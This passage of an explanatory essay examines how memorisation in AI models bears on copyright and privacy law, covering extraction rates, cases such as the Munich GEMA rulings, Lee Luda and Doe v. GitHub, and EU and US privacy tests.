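Another claimant might bring stronger evidence than Getty did. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which carefully designed prompts made diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, produce close matches of particular copyrighted photographs. Getty's prompts, which imitated the wording of its real captions, produced its trade mark instead. That helped a trade mark claim, on which Getty had limited success, but did not show that the weights contained any photograph.

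In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* quotes the judge's view that the appeal has "a real prospect of success" and concerns a pure question of law. Getty argues that something can be an "infringing copy" without being an actual copy. If the Court of Appeal agrees, memorisation will no longer matter to this kind of claim, because importing a model could infringe due to how its developer made it, even if nobody could extract an image from it. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

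### *Like Company v. Google*

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the German question for the whole EU, but its first generative AI case may not do so. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reused articles from its websites. Its claim rests on a separate right that press publishers have over the online use of their publications, not on copyright (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

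On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions do not bind the court, recommended that it not answer the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the articles, and in Szpunar's view training is not an "online use" anyway. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) adds the view that the mining exception generally permits training. This is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's suggestion that memorisation could put all training on protected works outside the exception. But *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) treats everything about training, including the status of the trained model, as hypothetical, and describes some of these views as provisional.

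The questions Szpunar does want the court to answer are about retrieval, in which Gemini fetches an article and uses it to write a reply. Text retrieved this way need not be in the model's weights, so a judgment limited to retrieval would not affect the Munich rulings.

Frequency does matter under the proposed rules. On Szpunar's approach, a single answer can be a reproduction if it copies an article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. A chatbot would normally have to do this systematically to infringe the right of making available. The Munich court similarly held that 176 attempts were too many for that right. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026.

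### Does extraction prove that there is a copy?

Legal scholars disagree about whether extraction shows that a model contains a copy in the legal sense. Two hypothetical fifty-token passages help to compare their arguments. Given a fixed prompt, a model outputs one passage once in every 3 attempts on average and the other once in every 100,000.

If $p$ is the extraction probability, the average probability per token (the geometric mean) is $p^{1/50}$, and the chance of at least one match in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$.

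| | 1 in 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability per token | 97.8% | 79.4% |
| Chance of a match within 176 attempts | almost 100% | 0.18% |
| Attempts needed for a 95% chance of a match | 8 | about 300,000 |
| Expected matches in a million attempts | about 333,000 | 10 |

If both passages are distinctive prose, the model has very probably memorised them. Even if it gave each correct token a 50% chance, which would be generous for such prose without memorisation, it would produce all fifty tokens only about once in a quadrillion attempts. Even the rarer passage is ten billion times more likely than that.

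Cooper and Grimmelmann would therefore treat both passages alike. US law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in fixed form, and from which the work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", if necessary with the aid of a machine. A disk that stores the weights is a material object, and the computer that runs the model is the machine. If the model outputs a long passage that was not in the prompt, the weights must encode that passage. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised. However, their definition of memorisation requires a substantial portion of the work, and fifty tokens might be a substantial portion of a short poem but not of a novel.

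Their argument needs a minimum probability, however, because a model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text some tiny chance. That a model could output a passage therefore doesn't show that it memorised the passage. The sensible comparison is with how likely the passage would be if the model had never seen it. The 1-in-100,000 passage is far more likely than that, although confirming this would take a great many attempts or direct access to the model's probabilities.

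Haviv and colleagues argue that extracting a text from a model does not prove that the model contains a copy in the legal sense, however often extraction succeeds. They compare a model to an encrypted PDF for which nobody has the key. The file holds all the information in the original, but they argue that it is not a copy because nobody can read it. Ordinary software can open a normal PDF without knowing what is in it, whereas a researcher who extracts *The Great Gatsby* starts by giving the model text from the book. Haviv and colleagues accept that some models contain copies, and call for a neutral test that, like a PDF reader, needs no prior knowledge of the text.

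The comparison with a lost key doesn't work well for the 1-in-3 passage, because anyone with the right prompt will probably see the passage within a few attempts. If the prompt is just a song title, the user has supplied almost none of the text. The comparison works better for the 1-in-100,000 passage, because someone has to recognise one match among tens of thousands of failures, which usually requires having the original. But having the original can't explain why the model produced the match. Picking the best of 100,000 outputs improves the odds by a factor of at most 100,000, and a model that had not memorised the passage would need a factor of about a quadrillion to produce it.

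Haviv and colleagues also argue that extraction depends on a deliberate act by the user. They cite the US *Cablevision* case, in which a court held that the subscribers who chose programmes to record had made the copies, not the company that ran the recording system. This may well help a developer who faces a claim about an output, but it is less relevant to a claim about the weights. The recordings in *Cablevision* were copies regardless of who made them, and the developer, not the user, trains the model.

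Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will take a functional approach and find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. The answer would then vary by work, so Llama 3.1 70B might contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley and Cooper find this unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely result under current law. Cooper also co-wrote the article with Grimmelmann, and Lemley has represented Meta and Anthropic in earlier cases.

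If their prediction is right, a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of the 1-in-3 passage, if the prompt is easy to write, but not of the 1-in-100,000 passage. This is the only one of the three approaches under which the difference in frequency is likely to decide the outcome. It also seems the easiest for a court to adopt, because judges could avoid declaring a model unlawful over text that hardly anyone could obtain.

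The number of attempts is a crude measure of difficulty, though. A reader who knows only a book's title may find it easier to try a simple prompt twenty times than to supply an exact 500-word extract once. A program could also run 100,000 attempts unattended, and at $10 per million tokens the output would cost about $50. Expert evidence on whether extraction is straightforward would therefore have to cover the prompt, the sampling settings and the cost, as well as the success rate.

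The Munich court accepted a rate of roughly one match in 176 attempts. Its reasoning sets no minimum, so one match in 100,000 identical prompts might also be enough. But a claimant who stopped at 176 attempts would have less than a 0.2% chance of finding a passage that rare.

### Removing the copy

Whether a court treats the model as a copy also affects the remedy. If only the outputs infringe, a developer may be able to comply by filtering them. Filtering does not remove a work stored in the weights, so it cannot cure the infringement if the model itself is an infringing copy.

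In the United States, section 503(b) of the Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to reproduce them. The second category might cover a model that outputs infringing text, even if the court does not consider the model itself a copy. The *New York Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models in its December 2023 complaint. But the court has discretion, and a judge may hesitate to destroy a system trained on millions of works when it has memorised only a few of them.

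The Munich court's orders about the models themselves apply only in Germany. According to Hogan Lovells, the court told OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that Suno must stop storing the six songs as parameters and stop offering the model in Germany. A company that cannot remove particular songs from its weights would have to withdraw the whole model from the country or train a new one, although it could still run the old model on servers elsewhere. The Suno order also forbids the company to copy the six songs for training in the United States. Conventus Law notes that the judgment does not address whether US courts would recognise or enforce it.

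## What privacy law asks about a single disclosure

A single disclosure can cause all the harm in a privacy case, but few laws make a developer liable for every disclosure, however unlikely. EU regulators ask whether the chance of obtaining someone's personal data from a model is insignificant, a strict test that still allows some risk. In the United States, a person who sues over the release of a private fact often has to show that it reached the public, and disclosure to one chatbot user may not be enough.

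### Why one disclosure can be enough

Suppose a woman has moved to escape a violent former partner, and a developer trained a chatbot on a document that contains her new address. The former partner asks the chatbot where she lives, and its answer includes her address. If nobody else ever asks, the rate of disclosure over a billion conversations is one in a billion, but the harm begins as soon as he reads the answer.

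If a chatbot gives a woman's new address to her former partner, she can't make him forget it. She may have to move again, and money will be poor compensation if he finds her first. It doesn't help her that the chatbot disclosed nothing about millions of other people. By contrast, a novelist who loses one sale to a chatbot loses a few dollars, which a court can order the developer to repay.

The former partner also has a motive to keep trying. Suppose the chatbot gives the right address in 1% of its replies to his question and a different made-up address in each of the others. If he asks 300 times, he has a 95% chance of seeing the right address at least once and will see it three times on average. An address that appears three times will stand out among hundreds that appear only once. Three disclosures in a billion conversations is still a tiny average rate.

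Most disclosures are less serious than this. A chatbot that gives out a plumber's business number probably helps the plumber. Disclosing a phone number can be harmless or dangerous, depending on whose it is and who receives it.

### Information in the wrong setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of **contextual integrity** explains this difference. People share information in settings such as a clinic or a friendship, and each setting has norms about who may pass on what. A disclosure violates privacy when it breaks those norms, even if the information was never secret. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies the theory to language models. It lists five features of any flow of information, and changing any one of them can change what people expect. In one of its examples, a man called Bob texts a support line during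 a mental health crisis. The table compares that message with a chatbot's later disclosure of it.

| Feature | Bob's message to the support line | A chatbot repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Bob | Bob |
| Sender | Bob | The chatbot's operator |
| Recipient | A counsellor | Whoever asks |
| Type of information | His mental health | His mental health |
| Terms of sharing | Confidential unless someone is in danger | None |

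The counsellor may pass Bob's details to the emergency services if his life is at risk, but the setting allows little other sharing. Brown and colleagues mention that Crisis Text Line, a prominent helpline, admitted sharing data to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. Under contextual integrity, that sharing was itself a violation, whether or not any model ever repeated any of the data.

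The theory also suggests that common measures of memorisation can miss private information. Testers often treat text that occurs many times in the training data as less sensitive, but a company credit card number may be in hundreds of internal emails and still be private. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for about a year before publishing. Models memorise repeated text most readily, so a secret repeated within a closed group may be sensitive and easy to extract. Removing duplicate documents may not help, because people can discuss the same secret in different words.

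A disclosure doesn't have to be verbatim. If Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob mentions it in a message to Charlie, Bob's message reveals her secret without repeating her words. A tester who searches a model's outputs for Alice's original sentence will miss this disclosure, and deleting everything Alice wrote from the training data won't remove Bob's message.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people wrote for public use. They argue that even differential privacy, a formal limit on how much one training record can affect a model, gives too little protection when one person's secret is spread over many records. Their recommendation is stricter than any of the laws discussed below. A regulator would also struggle to apply contextual integrity directly, because people disagree about the norms and the text alone rarely shows which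 norms applied.

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, built a chatbot called Lee Luda (also written Iruda) with the persona of a 20-year-old woman. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. The company had made it from private conversations on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service. Users of two earlier Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love, had submitted these conversations, and Science of Love gave them dating advice in return. According to The Korea Times (2021), the source of the data became known after the chatbot began giving out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers.

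Someone with a motive might have learned more than that. Asia Economy's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* reports claims that when users gave the chatbot an ex-lover's pet name, it imitated that person's tone. The company said it had de-identified all the training data.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation into Scatter Lab on 12 January 2021. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* summarises the decision of 28 April. Scatter Lab had trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It had also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, from which its chatbot selected replies.

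Lee Luda is a poor example of memorisation because the chatbot retrieved messages from a database. Such a chatbot can leak stored messages even if its weights contain none of them, and the prefix-suffix test would not have found the problem. For someone whose bank details reached a stranger, it made no difference whether the details came from the database or the weights.

The commission found eight violations. The apps' privacy policies had listed "new service development" as a purpose, and Scatter Lab had treated logging in as consent. According to Park's *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (2021), the commission did not accept this as consent to a service that could reveal people's conversations to others. Scatter Lab had also posted its AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub with 1,431 real messages, including 22 first names and 34 place names down to the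 district or neighbourhood. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists further violations, including collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and keeping the data of users who had left.

None of these findings depends on how often the chatbot disclosed anything. The commission punished Scatter Lab mainly for how it collected, used and kept the messages. The leaks drew public attention to the case, but the company would have lacked valid consent even if the chatbot had never given out an address.

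The penalty was 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, or roughly 15 cents for each of the 600,000 users. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay damages to users who had sued. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) gives the range as 100,000 to 400,000 won each, or about $73 to $290. The lowest award is nearly 600 times the penalty per user. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that the training was scientific research, which needs no consent. Scatter Lab has appealed.

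Even a proven leak does not guarantee damages in South Korea. In a case unrelated to AI, a hacker took data about 403,298 members of a website. One member sued over the loss of an email address and an encrypted password, and the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) dismissed the appeal on 4 December.

### An insignificant chance for every person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, but not to anonymous information. Developers therefore have a strong reason to argue that a trained model is anonymous, even when its training data contained many names.

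*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is the main guidance on whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to make regulators apply the GDPR consistently, adopted it at the request of the Irish regulator. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it and the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

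This test does not require a zero probability, which no language model could achieve. A model that outputs seven random digits will produce a given seven-digit phone number, on average, once in ten million attempts. The EDPB took the word "insignificant" from case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Breyer* (2016), the court held that someone is not identifiable if identifying them is illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The EDPB similarly tells regulators to consider the cost, the available technology, the training data and who can use the model. An internal model available only to employees may need less testing than a public one.

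The test is still strict, because the likelihood has to be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning every person whose data the developer used. Let $p_i(m)$ be the chance that someone using method $m$ obtains personal data about person $i$, and let $M$ be the set of methods people are reasonably likely to use. The quantity that has to be insignificant is then

$$\max_{i}\;\max_{m \in M}\; p_i(m),$$

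the chance for the most exposed person under the most effective of those methods. Suppose a developer trains a model on data about ten million people. For all but one of them the chance is zero, and for the remaining person it is 50%. The average is one in twenty million, which sounds insignificant, but the model fails the test.

The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", so two regulators could reach different conclusions from the same measurements. It does limit what a developer can offer as proof. A failed attack is evidence only that the model resists that attack. Regulators should also consider direct access to the model, so a filter on a chatbot's replies is not enough by itself to show that the weights are anonymous.

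A model that fails the test can still be legal, but the GDPR applies to it. The developer needs a legal basis for processing the data, and must respect people's rights over it and keep it secure. One possible basis is legitimate interest, which requires the developer to weigh its own interests against those of the people affected. A developer that claims anonymity without adequate evidence may breach its separate duty to demonstrate compliance.

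### Hamburg's view that models store no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the data protection commissioner in Hamburg (HmbBfDI) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. HmbBfDI's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models do not store personal data. On this view, the GDPR would still apply to training and to a chatbot's outputs, but nobody could demand that a developer erase personal data from the model itself. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully.

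A model splits the name Mia Müller into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and stores only numerical relationships between tokens. The commissioner's paper argues first that neither the tokens nor these relationships refer to a person in the way that a vehicle identification number does.

This argument would also imply that a printed address book contains no personal data, since its individual letters don't refer to anyone. Letters identify people when they are in the right order, so it matters whether the model's weights make it likely to put the fragments in that order. GPT-2 reproduced a real person's name, address and phone number, and the Munich court found the lyrics of nine songs in models that also work on tokens. The EDPB takes the same approach, treating encoded information as personal data if someone can recover it by reasonable means.

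The second argument is stronger. HmbBfDI points out that extraction attacks usually take expertise, money and access to the training data to check the results, and that bypassing a developer's safeguards might be illegal in Germany. Under *Breyer* these are good reasons to treat identification as unlikely, and the EDPB's opinion cites the same passage of that judgment. But they don't apply to every disclosure. A user can receive a stranger's address by accident, without attempting an attack, and someone looking for a particular person can check an address by going there instead of consulting the training data.

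In 2023, Denmark's regulator had already taken a position like Hamburg's, saying that an AI model contains no personal data and comparing it to a statistical report. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position in between. It treats the prompt as the key that identifies someone, so whether a model holds personal data depends on how likely people are to use that prompt in a given application. This is close to the EDPB's test, although the EDPB would also ask who might obtain the weights and use them elsewhere.

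Later official statements have mostly followed the EDPB. In July 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said that AI models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. France's regulator, the CNIL (2025), said the same month that the GDPR often applies to AI models because of what they memorise.

### Testing for a leak and responding to one

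France's guidance gives developers the most practical detail. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) tells them to document why they think a model is anonymous and, in most cases, to test it with attacks. Warning signs of memorisation include names or exact birth dates in the training data, unusual records, duplicates, and a model that is large relative to its data. Memorisation is still possible without any of these signs.

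Developers should start with easy attacks and move on to harder ones. In the CNIL's example, a hospital fine-tunes a language model on medical reports after the model has been trained on public text. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public text but not from the reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that simple prompts could extract the reports too, or it can try harder attacks and estimate the risk to patients separately. The second option takes more work, but it avoids treating a patient's diagnosis and a name on a public website as equally exposed.

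The CNIL also allows a developer to build a system around a model that is not anonymous. Use of the system may fall outside the GDPR if filters, access limits and other controls make the likelihood of extraction from it insignificant. The developer must always test the system with attacks, and users must have no reasonable way of accessing the underlying model. In June 2025 the CNIL and three partners began work on a tool for this kind of testing, according to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025).

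If someone extracts personal data, the developer has to consider whether a data breach has occurred. It must document any breach, notify the regulator within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk, and tell those people directly if the risk is high. One disclosure can therefore create legal duties, though it does not always show that the developer was at fault. The CNIL gives the example of a developer who tested the model properly, could not have foreseen a new attack and responded correctly when it came. In serious cases the regulator may still order the developer to retrain or delete the model.

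The Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2023, after hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a leak does not by itself prove that an organisation's security was inadequate. It also held that fear of misuse can count as damage, so a victim may have a claim before anyone has misused the data.

### US law and the number of recipients

The US claim that best fits a leaked secret is public disclosure of private facts. In most states, the plaintiff must show that the defendant gave publicity to a private matter, that the disclosure would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and that the public had no legitimate interest in it. Publicity means telling the public at large, or so many people that the matter is almost certain to become public knowledge. Telling one person or a small group is usually not enough, though some state courts make an exception when the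 recipients have a special relationship with the victim, such as colleagues or neighbours.

The woman in the earlier example would probably lose this claim, because the chatbot gave her address only to her former partner. She could argue that a chatbot that will give the address to anyone who asks has in effect published it, like a website that few people visit. It is unclear whether a court would agree, especially if the address appears in only 1% of replies. A claim over the GPT-2 contact details would fail because they were already on the public web.

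The usual contrast between copyright and privacy is almost reversed here, because disclosing a private fact to a single user usually doesn't support this claim, while giving that user one copy can infringe copyright.

Some federal statutes protect people against disclosure to a single recipient. Under the Video Privacy Protection Act, a video service that knowingly reveals what a customer has watched may owe at least $2,500, even if only one person finds out. But these laws apply to particular businesses. In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, Stout (2026) surveys five of them, covering health care, credit reporting, children's online services, finance and video, and argues that none applies to a developer merely because it trained a general-purpose model on text containing the kinds of information these laws cover. A hospital that used the model to disclose a patient's record could still be liable.

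Plaintiffs in federal court also need standing, which for damages means showing that they suffered a concrete harm. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had compared only first and last names when it flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a dealer refused to sell him a car.

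TransUnion had sent misleading credit reports about 1,853 of the 8,185 class members to outside businesses, and the Supreme Court held that those people could seek damages for the company's careless handling of their files. The other 6,332, or 77% of the class, could not, because their misleading files had stayed inside the company. The court compared those files to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

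A memorised address that no user has received is much like a letter left in a drawer and never sent. If courts accept the comparison, people whose data is in a model's weights won't be able to get damages in federal court just by showing that someone could extract the data. They might still be able to seek an injunction if the risk of disclosure is serious and imminent. State courts can set their own standing rules.

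*TransUnion* is more helpful to someone whose data did reach a user. The Court compared the harm to defamation, which requires only one reader besides the subject, so it did not require each report to have reached the public. Lower courts have sometimes required more when the information is true. In *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection* (2022), a debt collector had sent details of a man's debt to a company that printed its letters. The Eleventh Circuit compared this to public disclosure of private facts and held that he had no standing because the details had not become public.

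### Whether privacy law should weigh the odds

Stout, writing for the International Center for Law and Economics, warns regulators and commentators against treating language models as databases. A language model stores probabilities rather than records that can be looked up, and it rarely reproduces its training text. In recent tests by developers, large models completed only about 1% to 4% of passages verbatim. Stout argues that the people most exposed tend to be those with a large presence online, such as academics and journalists, and that rules based on the database comparison would discourage useful technology to prevent marginal harms. In Stout's view, the law should focus instead on "context, risk, and outputs".

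Before investigators blame memorisation, they need to rule out that the chatbot invented the information, such as a phone number, or quoted it from a document the user had just uploaded. Neither is a leak of training data. Stout would treat false statements about people as a separate problem, such as defamation, whereas the EDPB's opinion covers both accurate and inaccurate personal data inferred from a model.

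The rarity argument is weaker. Stout treats the 0.1% figure from the GPT-2 study as the rate of extraction, but it is a loose lower bound. Stout also says that models disproportionately memorise predictable material and gives addresses and phone numbers as examples. If that is right, a low rate for ordinary text is weak evidence about the risk to personal data. One person can also face a high risk even when the average is low, as in the example of the ten million people.

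The GDPR already requires security appropriate to the likelihood and severity of harm. A breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk need not be reported to the regulator, and the balancing test for legitimate interest takes account of how sensitive the data is. The serious disagreement is over whose likelihood of harm to measure. An average over all users or all training data suits a regulator deciding whether a technology does more good than harm overall. But a woman hiding from her former partner needs to know how likely the model is to give him her address when he asks for it.

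## Choosing prompts: ordinary use or deliberate attack

Testers can use ordinary prompts to estimate how much memorised text users receive, or adversarial prompts to find out what a determined person could obtain, including text that no user has ever received. The same model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

Some requests are neither ordinary in this sense nor attacks. Someone who asks a chatbot for the lyrics of "Atemlos" isn't trying to get around any safeguards, but does want the existing text and may use it instead of buying a copy. A man who enters his former partner's name and asks where she lives is also using the chatbot normally. A tester who sorts prompts only into "ordinary" and "adversarial" can easily miss such requests, although they matter a great deal to both copyright and privacy law.

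| Prompts | Whom they stand for | Legal question they help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of real conversations | Users as a whole | How much protected text has reached the public, for fair use |
| Direct requests for a named work or a named person's details | Someone who wants a free copy, or wants to find someone | Market harm if the practice spread; the risk to one person |
| Attacks by someone without the source text | A skilled outsider | Whether anyone could obtain personal data by means they are reasonably likely to use, for EU data protection law |
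| Long extracts from the training data | An auditor who already has the text | Whether the weights contain a copy |

OpenAI's figure of 0.00007% for the New York authors' books comes from conversation logs, so it belongs in the first row. The prefix-suffix test belongs in the last row.

### What ordinary prompts produce

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of ordinary prompts. The researchers assembled 3,696 prompts, none designed to extract training data, for 15 everyday tasks such as writing a travel blog post, a film review, a tutorial or a recommendation letter. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. These models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

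The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the team searched for matches in 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They counted verbatim matches of at least 50 consecutive characters as reproduced text, but discounted anything the model could have copied from the prompt. Their main measure was the overlap rate, the share of a text's characters in such matches. The average ranged from about 7% for Gemini 1.5 to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. The team also examined 72,839 replies from two public collections of real conversations with older models, and found similar rates.

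An overlap rate of 15% does not mean 15% of the output infringes copyright. Fifty characters is only about nine words, and many of the matches were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others were more distinctive. Claude 3 Opus wrote "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a handful of web pages.

To separate memorisation from common phrasing, the researchers ran the same search on human writing. They used short stories, film reviews and explanations that people posted online after the models' training ended. In all three categories the median human text had no 50-character match, but the median for some models was as high as 7.5%. The human average for film reviews was still more than 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 human reviews that overlapped with web text by at least 80%, 101 contained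 verbatim copies of older reviews on the same site.

A comparison of news articles gives more direct evidence of memorisation. When the team asked models for articles about real events, the overlap rate was almost twice as high for events before the end of a model's training as for later events. Journalists use the same stock phrases in both periods, so these alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

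The overlap rate varied widely by task. It averaged more than 27% for encyclopaedia articles, and every explanatory task produced more overlap than every creative one. Aerni and colleagues weighted the tasks equally in their averages, but a company's customers won't request them equally often. A tester who wants to estimate what users receive should sample the product's real traffic, or at least weight each task by how common it is.

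The researchers kept only the first exchange of each real conversation in the two public collections, and only if the reply was at least 500 characters long. That is reasonable for studying long answers, but it would miss a user who asked for a chapter one page at a time, or a one-line reply containing an address.

### Ordinary use has a worst case too

Long reproductions were rare in this study. About 2.5% of the texts contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code when asked for a tutorial on setting up a web server. Some texts consisted almost entirely of existing material, often from several different web pages.

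A rate of 0.01% is one text in 10,000. If a chatbot wrote ten million texts a day with the same mix of tasks, it would produce about a thousand of these long reproductions daily without anyone attacking it. Most of the users who received them would not know they were reading someone else's words.

The black holes passage is about 200 words long, roughly four times as much text as the experts' attacks recovered in *Kadrey*. Those experts were looking only for the plaintiffs' books, while Aerni and colleagues accepted a match with any page in a huge collection. A test with mild prompts can find longer copies than an attack if the test covers many more texts. The longest match in a broad test is therefore weak evidence of how much a model has memorised of any particular plaintiff's work.

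The researchers also tested two system prompts, which are instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. One was adapted from Anthropic's Claude interface and didn't mention copying. The other told the model to write text that nobody could find online. The second prompt cut the average overlap rate from about 16% to about 6% for the Llama models, and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models.

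Even with that instruction, models sometimes reproduced 600 to 700 characters of existing text. The Claude-style prompt made no difference to matches longer than about 100 characters. A developer who reported only the average could truthfully say that a simple instruction had removed more than half of Llama's overlap, even if most of that reduction came from stock phrases that wouldn't matter in court and a few long passages remained. Developers who test with ordinary prompts still have to choose whether to report the average or the worst case.

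### Why Carlini's rates say little about copyright

Many of the memorisation studies that lawyers cite used deliberate attacks on the models. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who co-wrote several of these studies, found that lawyers on opposing sides were citing the same papers. In March 2025 he published an essay explaining what the papers could not show.

Carlini's papers were about privacy. In the essay's main example, a hospital trains a model on patient data and releases it, and an attacker then recovers someone's medical records. The researchers therefore looked for things like phone numbers, addresses and photographs of faces, rather than poems, which an attacker would have little reason to extract. They prompted the models adversarially to find the worst case. They reported lower bounds on how much the models had memorised, because a handful of proven leaks was enough to show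 that a model was unsafe for private data. Some readers of the GPT-2 study nonetheless took its roughly 600 confirmed examples for everything the model had memorised.

These choices distort the results in different directions, so a lawyer cannot multiply one of the reported rates by a fixed factor to get the rate at which a chatbot gives its users protected text. Attacks tend to overstate what ordinary users receive, while lower bounds understate what the weights contain. Searching for personal data may overstate or understate how much creative work a model has memorised.

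Carlini thinks the papers support only the conclusion that models sometimes output their training data. A developer therefore can't claim that reproduction is impossible, and a plaintiff can't cite the papers to show that a model will recite a whole book, which Carlini considers improbable but not impossible. He advises lawyers to gather evidence about the particular model and works in dispute, and Lemley and Cooper's contrasting results for Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim* support that advice.

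The essay's warning applies mainly to rates. If a court asks whether a model contains a copy of a particular work, as the Munich court did, extracting that work is directly relevant, even if the method came from privacy research. Haviv and colleagues, who cite the essay, doubt that extraction is directly relevant even then. They want testers to instead assess the risk that a model's outputs infringe copyright.

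### "Rarely" in the Copilot ruling

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. Developers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, whose Codex model powered Copilot. One of their claims relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts the removal of copyright information such as an author's name or licence terms. The court had already held that this claim required Copilot to output identical copies. To show that it would, the developers cited Carlini and colleagues' finding that larger models memorise more.

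In *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was not persuaded and dismissed the claim. The judge noted that the study was not exclusively about Copilot or Codex and did not concern the developers' own code, which are both good reasons for caution. The judge then wrote that the study "concluded" that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations", and that most memorised output appears only after a user enters long excerpts very similar to the training data.

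The study didn't conclude this, because the researchers had not tested Copilot. They wrote that Copilot "reportedly" behaves this way and cited a report by GitHub. The order omits "reportedly", so a defendant's research on its own product appeared in the ruling as the finding of independent academics. Carlini says in his essay that the team never measured Copilot, but he also praises the court's reading of the study and doesn't mention the misattribution.

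The original research is still useful because it measured ordinary use. GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 suggestions that Copilot had made to nearly 300 employees writing Python code. Software found 473 overlaps of at least 60 "words" with the training data, counting punctuation marks as words. An engineer then removed near-repeats, repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and code that almost everyone writes the same way. That left 41 "recitations", or about one for every ten weeks that an employee used Copilot.

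Whether this is rare depends on the unit.

| Unit | Recitations |
|---|---|
| Per suggestion | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Per user | About 1 every ten weeks |
| Across 400,000 users at the same rate | About 40,000 a week, or 1 every 15 seconds |

The last row uses the number of subscribers Copilot gained in its first month, according to *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023). The row is only an illustration, because other programmers may work differently from GitHub's employees, and GitHub later changed Copilot in a way that would have blocked some of these suggestions.

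The report also contradicts the claim, in the sentence the court quoted, that Copilot recites code only after the user has entered a long excerpt. GitHub found that Copilot mostly recited code near the beginning of a file, when it had little context.

The study also found that all 41 recited passages appeared in at least ten files in the training data, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. This finding would have helped the defendants more, because the developers had to show that Copilot would copy their own code, and none of the recitations were of code found in only one or two places.

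The claim would probably have failed even without the disputed sentence. The developers had conceded that Copilot more often modified code than copied it, and they had tried and failed to make Copilot reproduce their code exactly. The judge also sensibly asked whether such copies were plausible in Copilot's "normal operation". Ordinary-use data is the right evidence for that question, but a court should know who collected it. The developers' contract claim over open-source licences survived.

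### 109 images out of how many?

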